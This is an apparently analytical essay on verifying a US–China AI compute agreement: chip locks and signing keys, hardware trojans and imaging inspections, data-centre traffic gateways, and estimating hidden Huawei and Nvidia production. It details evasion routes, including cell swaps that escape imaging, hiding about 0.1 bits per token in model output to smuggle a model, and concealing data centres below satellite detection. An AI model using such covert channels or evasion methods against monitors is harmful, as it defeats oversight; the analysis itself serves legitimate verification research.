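A quorum doesn't necessarily let the rival block a licence. If a licence needs k votes out of n, a state can block it alone only if it holds n − k + 1 votes. When three of five signatures are needed, that is three votes. China, with one vote, couldn't block licences for American chips if the United States and two allies always signed them. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block decisions alone, partly because a majority could otherwise write rules that target one country's chips. If the major states get those votes, the quorum works much like joint signing between them.

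If any one of several states can sign a chip's license, the chip stops only when all of them refuse, which protects against abuse. This could work well against a smuggler, but it would place almost no limit on the United States or China if each could license its own chips.

If a neutral agent held the keys, neither government would have direct power over the locks, but both would have to trust the agent. Petrie and colleagues think such a body would be extremely difficult to find or create, and propose the guarantee processor as a mechanical substitute. Ansari says that researchers have proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several independent jurisdictions, but that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

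*AI 2040* also describes an option that needs no cryptographic keys. Each side could build its new data centres in third countries, with American ones in, say, Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The hope in *AI 2040* is that this would not start a world war. But a government could carry out the threat only once, and doing so would destroy the chips.

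Any arrangement that requires every state's signature also needs a plan for deadlock. If the rules expire and one state won't sign new ones, every chip stops, and that state can demand almost anything. Aarne and Petrie would require all the approving states to sign a change to the rules, but only some of them to sign an extension. This leaves a smaller problem, because a state could publicly accept tighter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension would help, as would having chips attest to which version of the rules they run. The states could also keep their signing keys in devices that number every signature and refuse to issue conflicting ones.

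Losing a key would be serious, because the chips that need it would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. In a reciprocal bargain, the chips' owner couldn't hold a usable backup of the rival's key, because it could then license its own chips. Third countries might each hold part of a backup instead.

### The mutual veto when one side can make its own chips

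In the mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie describe, a side's bargaining power depends on how much of the other's computing it can switch off. If both sides locked all their chips, China could withhold licences from roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States once this year's output is running, while the United States could withhold them from perhaps two or three million in China. Because the United States has more computing to lose, China could ask for a slower pace or a share of the technology and expect Washington to take the request seriously.

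The United States might be able to compensate China with lasting access to a leading American model while protecting the developer's secrets. Under what Petrie and colleagues call "controlled deployment", a country runs another's model on its own locked chips but cannot copy or alter it. The developer cannot see how the country uses the model or take it back.

Aarne and Petrie concede that the bargain looks different once China can leave gradually by making chips without locks. They suggest spreading supply chains so that no bloc can make chips alone, but China is moving towards self-sufficiency.

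If American chips kept running, a Chinese exit would be slow, because China would add only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year at 2026 rates. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, cites a lower estimate from IFP, which puts Huawei's output this year at 1% to 2% of American production. But if China first built up a million unlocked H100-equivalents and then stopped licensing American chips, its new capacity would have to compete only with whatever the United States could still run, instead of with 30 million H100-equivalents.

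A slow Chinese exit therefore gives the United States little protection unless it notices the unlocked production early and can respond without a Chinese signature. This problem most weakens joint signing and the arrangement in which each side holds the only key to the other's chips. In both, the American key loses value with every unlocked chip China makes, while the Chinese key keeps its full power over American chips.

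China's departure would do less damage under a quorum, because the other members could still license American chips. It would also do less damage under an escrow agent instructed to release the American locks if China left. It would do almost none if any one state could sign, but that arrangement would give China little reassurance. In general, the more an arrangement reassures China, the more it exposes the United States to China's departure.

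A possible compromise is joint signing with a release clause, which would let a group of third countries sign in China's place if inspectors found that China was making unlocked chips. Beijing would worry that the group might use this power without good cause, especially if its members were the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose factories and machines American chips depend on. China would find members with fewer ties to Washington easier to accept, but the United States would find them harder to rely on.

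### When one side frees its chips first

Aarne and Petrie worry about a more sudden failure. Suppose the two countries have a ruleset agreement in which any change requires both signatures. One country secretly finds a way to free many of its own chips from the limits, then refuses to sign any change. The other country's chips remain under the old limits, so only the cheating country can train models beyond them.

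The harm from a withheld signature depends on what the signature controls. If one government alone can extend the existing rules, the victim's chips keep working within the limits. If extensions need both signatures, the chips stop when the rules expire. Operating licences that need the rival's approval have the same effect. A government that cheats could then free its own chips and also stop the other side's.

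Either country could do this, and Aarne and Petrie think that possibility alone might make a ruleset agreement unacceptable to major states. They suggest some protection, such as putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, so that a flaw in one wouldn't be enough. But a country with its own supply chain can reach the same position without finding a flaw, by making chips that never had a lock, and better locks wouldn't prevent this.

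### Whether the chips should only report

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, provided the checks work. If one side detects the other cheating under a verification-only agreement, it can drop the limits at once, because its chips never blocked anything. Under a ruleset, it must first unlock or replace its chips while the cheater's lead grows. A smaller expected lead makes cheating less tempting, as their payoff model also implies.

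The case for a ruleset is that a verification-only agreement can collapse overnight. Both sides would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, and could use them all for the banned work once trust broke down. A ruleset would prevent this race. It would also be safer if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie didn't find that especially plausible in April 2025. They also suggest that fear of a dangerous collapse might help keep both sides in a verification-only agreement, which may be true but is uncomfortable to rely on.

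The case for verification-only locks is stronger, at least for Washington, when only China has an independent chip supply chain. A ruleset would prevent a sudden American exit while leaving China a slower way out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) helps show how much that delay matters. It models a pause in which the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had stopped. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months. In the paper's main example, cooperation is sustainable only while the leader has at least 6.89 months to respond. Below that, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

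If the leader can restart immediately, as it could under a verification-only agreement, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. But if its chips stay locked and it needs ten months to field an unlocked frontier cluster, only two of the original 12 months remain, so the agreement fails the test on its first day. Gan's numbers come from an illustrative scenario with assumed national payoffs, and a leader with some unlocked chips in reserve would do better, but moderate changes to the numbers probably wouldn't close the gap.

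China has good reason to see this differently. Beijing would learn through verification that the United States had broken its promise, but would then have to race with less than a tenth of the computing power. A warning doesn't solve the commitment problem that led people to propose locks. More Chinese chips would strengthen Beijing's response but leave Washington less time. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much computing as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

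Petrie and colleagues describe a middle option, in which each country locks its own chips to agreed rules for a fixed period and cannot cancel early. Each would renew before the period ended, so a missed renewal would be a warning to the other side. The rival's signature isn't needed, so a country that cheated could not keep the other's chips locked indefinitely. With three-month commitments, the leader in Gan's example would have at least nine of the original 12 months left to respond. That is enough to pass the test at first, but the arrangement would stop passing sooner than a verification-only agreement would. China would get a few months in which American chips could not be used to break the rules, but it could not veto how they were used afterwards.

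## Checking locks built in the other side's factories

All these key arrangements assume that the locks work as designed. Each government would have to ask whether a lock binds the other side's chips, and whether the lock gives anyone secret power over the government's own chips. To address both concerns, Petrie and Aarne require that a lock have no deliberate flaw that lets insiders escape its rules, and no backdoor, meaning a hidden way to spy on the chip or control it.

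A government can rule out backdoors most easily in a lock its own engineers built. But those engineers could also have left their government a way around the lock, so the other side has little reason to believe the lock constrains that government.

Beijing would worry that Nvidia's designers had added a bypass at Washington's request. Chinese inspectors could in principle visit TSMC, but Taiwan would have to admit officials of a government that claims the island. Washington would worry about backdoors too, because it doesn't control TSMC's factories. Moving production to the United States would help only partly, since a researcher quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* points out that spies can work in American factories too.

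If Chinese engineers built the whole lock on Huawei's chips, Beijing could be fairly confident that it contained no American backdoor. Washington would have very little basis for trusting the lock, because the designers, the factory and the packaging plant all answer to the government it is supposed to restrain.

### What the H20 dispute suggests about Beijing

In 2025 China accused Nvidia of selling it H20 chips with backdoors. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to meet American export rules. That May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill on verifying where exported chips are, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

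On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

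The regulator's announcement gave no technical evidence, and Beijing also had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. We can therefore learn less from the dispute about the H20 than about how Beijing might treat an American-made lock, because the accusation drew on controls that American politicians were openly proposing, and a chip lock is such a control. A reciprocal bargain would at least give China a key and a say in the rules, which might matter a good deal.

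Nvidia could deny the charge but had no agreed way to disprove it. Any company that built locks would have the same problem. Nvidia would also have to explain why it was now installing the kind of switch it had called dangerous.

### From the design to the test bench

Aarne and Petrie propose a series of production checks, starting with the design. Commercial security chips already exist, but their makers usually designed them against weaker attackers and were in a hurry to sell. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design, offer a better starting point. Reviewers could still miss a subtle weakness. For example, people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

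Aarne and Petrie propose making the designers justify every choice, so that a choice with a hidden purpose would stand out. A very suspicious state might insist on a new design that both sides' engineers drew up together. This seems most useful for the enclosure, because mathematical methods can prove a good deal about software and logic circuits but much less about a physical barrier.

Overseers would then check that the factory makes what the reviewers approved. Each major bloc would keep someone on site, supported by cameras, access controls and background checks on staff. Some machines could be set up to make only the approved design unless an inspector authorised another. Finished parts would travel in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

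Companies would object to the overseers. TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the firms and their governments will resist joint checks that might reveal those secrets. China would further object that American inspectors at SMIC could learn which foreign machines and materials the company depends on most, and that Washington could then restrict them.

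A separate guarantee processor would make inspection easier, since an older and less secretive factory could probably make such a simple chip. But a manufacturer could divert some AI chips before anyone fitted the processor, which it couldn't do if both were on the same piece of silicon. Inspectors would therefore have to count the AI chips as well as examine the processors.

After production, someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips from each production line going to randomly chosen laboratories. The tests would catch ordinary faults and crude tampering. They would not reliably catch a malicious circuit that waits for a rare trigger, as Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, because testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs.

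### What a random sample can catch

Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. Suppose they pick each device with probability p. They miss any particular altered device with probability 1 − p, and they miss all n altered devices with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one device in 1,000. If a factory slipped in 1,000 altered devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 altered devices the chance falls to about 10%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.9%. To have a 99% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices, inspectors would need to sample about one device in 220.

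These odds are good enough for enforcing a limit on frontier training. A state would need tens of thousands of altered chips to break the limit, and some of them would almost certainly show up in the sample. But a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of a protected data centre, and checking a sample would catch that device only once in 1,000 attempts. Aarne and Petrie would also give each customer a random mix of devices, so that a buyer who knew about a bad batch couldn't arrange to receive it.

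The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every altered device they open. If they recognised only half, the 63% chance would fall to 39%. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by doing the most thorough imaging on only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten, they would have less than a 10% chance of finding a change that only this imaging can reveal.

A factory could also alter the masks, the templates that carry a circuit's pattern, to put the same flaw in every chip. Any sample would then contain the flaw, but inspectors would still have to be able to see it.

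### What imaging has found so far

The best public evidence comes from an experiment in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) on four chips made with progressively finer manufacturing processes. Designers build such chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do a simple logical job. One team planted ten differences between each chip and its design files, some of them added cells and others replaced cells. Another team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the files.

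| Process | Planted changes found | False alarms | Area imaged | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells at 28 nm, where the software caught only half of the replacements. The false alarms were few enough for people to check by hand.

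Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. This method found every planted change. But those changes were chosen at random, and a clever attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see. Five pairs of cells at 28 nm, one at 40 nm and one at 90 nm do different jobs but have identical via patterns, so the method can't tell them apart. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

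Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor to show what an attacker could do, but they did not manufacture the altered chip. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version gave every program the highest privileges. A similar swap in a guarantee processor might make it accept an expired licence.

Better microscopes would not fully solve this problem, because the cells look alike, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the resemblance to grow at smaller sizes. At 28 nm, designers can leave out the nine troublesome cell types, so that any swap to one of them would stand out. Doing this in the researchers' test design increased its area by 0.013% and worsened timing and power by less than 0.05% each. The two governments could apply this rule to the design of a new guarantee processor, but it would come too late for Ascend chips already in production.

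The experiments also assume a fairly limited attacker, who swaps one standard cell for another. A factory can instead change how the silicon is chemically treated, which alters a circuit's behavior without changing its visible shape. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but imaging a whole chip this way is costly. The suspected attacker for Ascend chips is the state where the factory stands, so American inspectors could not safely rule this method out.

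Today's AI chips are several generations denser than any chip in these experiments. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a leading-edge chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical, so even a perfect result on one chip would leave doubt about the next. At the pace of the 28 nm test, a single microscope would need about 20 months to image one 400 mm² logic die from an Ascend 950, and the die's finer features would make it take longer.

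A guarantee processor is a much more realistic target. If it occupied 10 mm² at 28 nm, one microscope could image it in about 16 days. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips this year, and imaging one processor for every 1,000 chips would take about 64 microscopes running all year. That would be expensive, but governments could afford it.

Designers can also try to lay out a chip so that attackers have no room to add malicious circuits. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams hardened chip layouts for a 7 nm process while three experts attacked them. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) also finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends layers of checks by neutral third parties, with the strictest checks for the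 most critical chips. Taiwan might find it easier to admit a neutral third party than officials from Beijing.

### Building locks without trusting the other builder

In Aarne and Petrie's paired design, each AI chip has two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. Everything passes through both, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. If China hid a bypass in its own processor, the American one would still reject an expired licence. Aarne and Petrie think chip buyers could accept the extra cost if security rose from, say, 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

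This design is better at enforcing a lock than at preventing secret control of the chip. Because a mismatch locks the device, either processor could stop the chip by deliberately giving a wrong answer. A hidden trigger in an American processor could shut down an Ascend chip before its licence expires. Letting the chip run after a mismatch would remove this danger, but then a bypass in either processor would work again. In a mutual veto, each side can already stop the other's chips within days or weeks, so the hidden trigger would mainly add speed and secrecy. Under a verification-only agreement, the trigger would give one side a power to stop the other's chips that it didn't have before.

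Supply would be difficult too. Huawei would need an American processor for every chip it made, and Washington could hold up Huawei's production by delaying deliveries. Beijing seems very unlikely to agree to this after the H20 dispute. Washington would probably be just as reluctant to put millions of Chinese processors in American data centres.

The circuit that compares the two processors' answers would also need a trusted enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each built by a different bloc. More simply, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. China would then have every reason to make the enclosures on American chips hard to open, and vice versa. A builder would gain little by hiding a weakness, since it couldn't reach the enclosures in the other side's data centres. Enclosures that disable the chip when they detect tampering would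 need closer inspection, because a hidden trigger in them could destroy chips.

Trading places in this way does not work for the guarantee processor. An enclosure only has to keep people out, but the processor handles the chip's licences and instructions. If the United States built the processors for Chinese chips, it could plant a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict those chips in ways China never agreed to. It might be able to exploit the flaw just by sending a message over the network, so keeping American engineers out of the building would give China little protection.

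### Watching Ascend chips from outside

If Washington could not verify the locks on Ascend chips, inspectors could still monitor the chips from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes sensors and network taps that could be added to existing data centres. Inspectors would not have to wait for chips with built-in locks to replace older ones, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

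Most outside checks can monitor chips but cannot stop them. They would suit an agreement limited to verification on both sides. If American chips carried locks while Ascend chips had only sensors around them, the agreement would be close to a unilateral lock.

**Power.** A data centre's electricity use shows roughly how hard its chips are working. Inspectors could compare it with the jobs the owner has declared, and a large gap would suggest a hidden job. It is harder to tell what kind of job is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as likely to be difficult when a state tries to disguise the work, although temporary access to the code would help. Inspectors would also need to know how much power each job should use on Ascend hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power from outside, but Baker and colleagues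 list the sensors and the modelling among the open problems.

**Network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data going in and out. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors can pick some hashes at random and ask the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. By the same formula as for sampled chips, 3,200 such requests would have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who had misreported one record in 1,000.

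The gateway's main advantage is that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so each side can copy and check what the other's equipment sends. The gateway also rewrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

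Information could still leak out through AI models' answers, because rerunning a model does not always reproduce exactly the same text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or word fragment, that a model writes. In a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway also relies on inspectors to ensure there is no other way to communicate with the outside. It doesn't directly stop secret work inside the building, so inspectors would also want taps between the chips.

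Inspectors could rerun a random part of a declared job and check whether the results match. Exact repetition is becoming more practical. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems for running models already give identical results on the same hardware with the same settings, and that in April 2026 DeepSeek released software that does this for a large production model. To rerun Chinese work, inspectors would probably need Ascend chips of their own. They wouldn't have to trust those chips if they controlled every cable leading out of the facility, but they would still need a data centre that both governments trusted with company secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a tall order.

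The same report proposes a physical restriction that is closer to a lock. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, though the owner could undo it after expelling the inspectors. The restriction would probably limit China more than the United States, because Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting thousands of them.

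As of late 2026, none of this is ready to support an agreement between rival states. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built or tested their gateway, though they think a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research had advanced substantially. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects its first hardware design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow, according to its *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page.

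A demonstration gateway would be cheap, so it seems a sensible place for the two governments to start. They could test it on one American and one Chinese cluster before agreeing on any locks. Inspections should be fairly easy to accept, since Harack and colleagues think an inspector visiting a data centre would see little beyond the layout, equipment and cabling. But the test would cover only data centres that the governments had declared.

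## Finding chips made outside the agreement

Locks, sensors and gateways only work on chips that inspectors know about. China could put a working lock on every Ascend chip it declared and still have SMIC make undeclared ones. The United States could hide chips too, for instance with a contractor or at a classified site.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because better algorithms will make it possible to break the rules with smaller and smaller sites. If inspectors could track all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But they don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement,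 which a reciprocal lock depends on.

### What each side can count from outside

Nvidia is a listed company, so its accounts are a good starting point for a foreign government estimating how many chips it sells. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from its quarterly revenue and the reported prices of its chips. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which was about 15% too low for Blackwell but about 2% too low in total.

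TSMC's accounts are nearly as useful. Epoch AI uses them to estimate how many wafers TSMC makes on its 3-nanometre process, and Epoch's estimates for each quarter of 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

Huawei publishes no comparable figures, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates. Some Chinese firms disclose more. Cambricon, a smaller chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 were data-centre chips. The research firm IDC counted about 116,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

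Outside estimates of SMIC's capacity differ much more. CSIS estimated, according to TrendForce, that SMIC could process only 20,000 wafers a month at the 7-nanometre class. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Some of the difference may be because capacity grew between the two estimates.

Equipment sales give Washington one good source of information on Chinese factories, because foreign companies sold them many of their machines. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Washington can learn from these sales what a factory is able to make, but not its actual output. It will learn less as SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, replaces foreign suppliers.

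| Source | What China can learn about American chips | What the United States can learn about Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Nvidia's total sales, to within a few percent | Cambricon's sales, but not Huawei's |
| Foundry records | TSMC's wafer output, to within roughly 13% | SMIC's capacity, to within a factor of about two |
| Building permits | Details of many large sites | Probably much less |
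| The press | Leaks, court cases and congressional inquiries | Mostly leaks to foreign reporters and analysts |
| Satellites | Large sites | Large sites |
| Imported machines | Broad sales figures from ASML's accounts | What foreign toolmakers sold to SMIC and Huawei |
| Spying | Unknown | Unknown |

### The dispute over Huawei's 2025 output

In 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Private analysts expected several times as many. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports the Mizuho forecast in the table, and Epoch AI reports Bernstein's.

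| Who made the estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 at most |
| Mizuho, in May 2025 | 700,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, in September 2025 | 805,000 |
| IDC, reported in April 2026 | 812,000 |

Epoch AI suspects that the official figure covered only chips made entirely in China. If so, the figure may have been correct, but anyone who took it for Huawei's total would have expected only a quarter of the chips IDC later counted.

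Even analysts who roughly agreed on the number of chips disagreed about the computing power. The forecasts by Bernstein and by Patel and colleagues differed by 15% in the number of chips, but Bernstein expected equal numbers of the older 910B and the stronger 910C, while Patel and colleagues expected mostly 910Cs. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's forecast comes to about 390,000 H100-equivalents and Patel and colleagues' to about 550,000, a difference of about 40%.

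The later estimates cluster around 800,000, which is encouraging, although analysts often borrow from one another. IDC's figure appeared three months after the year ended and counts shipments, so it might have missed any batch Huawei secretly kept for a government project.

### Whether openness makes the leader easier to check

American openness would help Beijing estimate how much computing the United States has, but would help much less in ruling out a secret project. An error of 2% on 7 million Nvidia chips is about 160,000 chips, which is more than the little over 100,000 H100s that frontier developers were typically using in 2025. Google and Amazon disclose less than Nvidia, so the error on their chips is probably larger.

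The size of the American stock makes this worse. If each country hid 5% of its chips, the United States would be hiding about 1.5 million H100-equivalents out of 30 million, more than all of Colossus 2, and China about 90,000 of the 1.8 million on its territory. Beijing therefore needs a much more precise count of American chips than Washington needs of Chinese ones, and it may not get one even with better sources.

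Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number is a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

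It is also easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI had identified sites holding only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, though it was looking only for large sites. China might know how many chips an American cloud company had bought without knowing which buildings held them, who was renting them or what they were computing. American openness is also partly a choice, because the US government could classify a project and ask its suppliers to reveal as little as the law allowed.

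### Searching for the buildings

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten think this works reliably down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site could use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site would fit in a 12-metre container.

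The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single small study by Joshua Clymer. He wrote software that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better than this software.

The same 10-megawatt limit favours the United States, because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same computing power. Ten megawatts would supply fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents at the power use estimated for Huawei's Horinger site, and about 12,000 at Colossus 2's rate. China would therefore need about 21 sites just under the limit to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, while the United States would need about nine.

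Splitting a project up like this may become easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that many sites with, say, 5,000 chips each could eventually carry out a large training run together. Partly for that reason, it recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. But more sites also mean more staff who might talk, so whistleblowers could help expose sites that satellites miss.

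A government hiding a site could also generate its own electricity or build underground. Seismic sensors might detect vibration from buried cooling equipment, but they would have to be nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

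### Known factories with unknown output

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about tracking new chips, because production depends on TSMC, ASML's EUV machines and three HBM makers. The argument is strong for Nvidia's chips, but as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands, Huawei will be able to make more and more of its Ascend chips without any of these suppliers.

They also argue that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today because it would have to be so large and complex. That is probably right, but China does not need one, because it could make the chips at SMIC's known plants. Outsiders cannot see how many of the wafers there carry AI chips and how many carry phone chips.

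Inspectors would learn more at memory and packaging plants than at logic fabs. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Unexplained HBM is therefore a stronger sign of undeclared AI chips than unexplained logic wafers are.

China's chip supply chain is concentrated enough to inspect, but it is spreading. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates several new plants, and cite reports that these could together outproduce SMIC. Several packaging firms are also learning to finish CXMT's memory. Watching Huawei's chips would not be enough, because Huawei supplied only about half of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese vendors shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped another 265,000.

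Inspecting Chinese production would probably stay affordable for several years, if Beijing allowed it.

### What the proposed agreement would ask of SMIC and Huawei

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains draft rules under which a new Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the memory and logic plants through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. If tracking wasn't feasible or wasn't in place at a factory, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until the body approved the monitoring.

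China would have to admit monitors to SMIC's advanced lines, any Huawei plants that could make AI chips, CXMT's HBM lines and the packaging firms. Most of its new AI computing would stop until it agreed. TSMC could probably satisfy the rules sooner. The *International Agreement* paper notes that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the inspection agency, and suggests a similar one for chips. Beijing could reasonably see the article as a demand that China halt first.

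The rules on machines might be even harder for Huawei to accept. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even within one country, would need consensus on an Executive Council that began with the United States and China, so SiCarrier would need American consent to deliver a machine to a Huawei plant. Beijing would gain something too, since ASML would need Chinese consent to deliver machines to TSMC's factory in Arizona. The draft is stricter about machines than chips because chips last only a few years, and because of the worry that a country might join, build up an industry and then leave.

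A halt would also be hard to check from outside, since SMIC would keep making phone chips with the same machines. The draft cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles and sometimes x-ray them, but could not enter the plants. That worked because missiles are big, but somebody could carry thousands of AI dies out of a factory in a suitcase, so chip inspectors would have to count the dies inside the factory.

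The council's members could also veto the technical body's decisions. China could presumably block a ruling that one of its plants had failed, and the United States could block a ruling that it had passed. The draft makes uncertainty count against the plant, as a worried rival would want, but it still relies on the plant's government to enforce the halt.

### A material balance for one factory

Nuclear inspectors use a method called a material balance. They compare what enters a plant with what leaves and what remains, then investigate any difference. Chip inspectors could do the same with wafers, dies and memory.

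The following example is illustrative. Suppose SMIC starts 10,000 wafers a month for an AI chip with two logic dies, and each wafer has room for 80 dies. That is about how many dies of the 910C's size fit on a standard wafer. The true yield, or share of dies that work, is 50%, but the factory declares 40%. The number of hidden dies is:

wafers × die sites per wafer × (true yield − declared yield) = 10,000 × 80 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 80,000

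Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million HBM stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each. The monthly accounts would then look like this:

| Each month | Declared | True | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die sites | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Working dies | 320,000 | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| Two-die chips | 160,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| HBM stacks needed | 1.28 million | 1.6 million | 320,000 |

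If the hidden chips were as powerful as the 910C, they would add about 31,000 H100-equivalents a month, enough to give China a secret cluster of 100,000 in a little over three months. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a CSIS finding that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. With the same losses, the cluster would take a little over four months.

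An outsider would have trouble spotting the false yield. For SMIC's real 7-nanometre production in 2025, CSIS estimated a yield of around 20% and Mizuho estimated around 30% for the 910C, a gap as large as the lie in the example. The true yield also rises as engineers gain experience, so reporting last year's true yield again could hide this year's extra dies.

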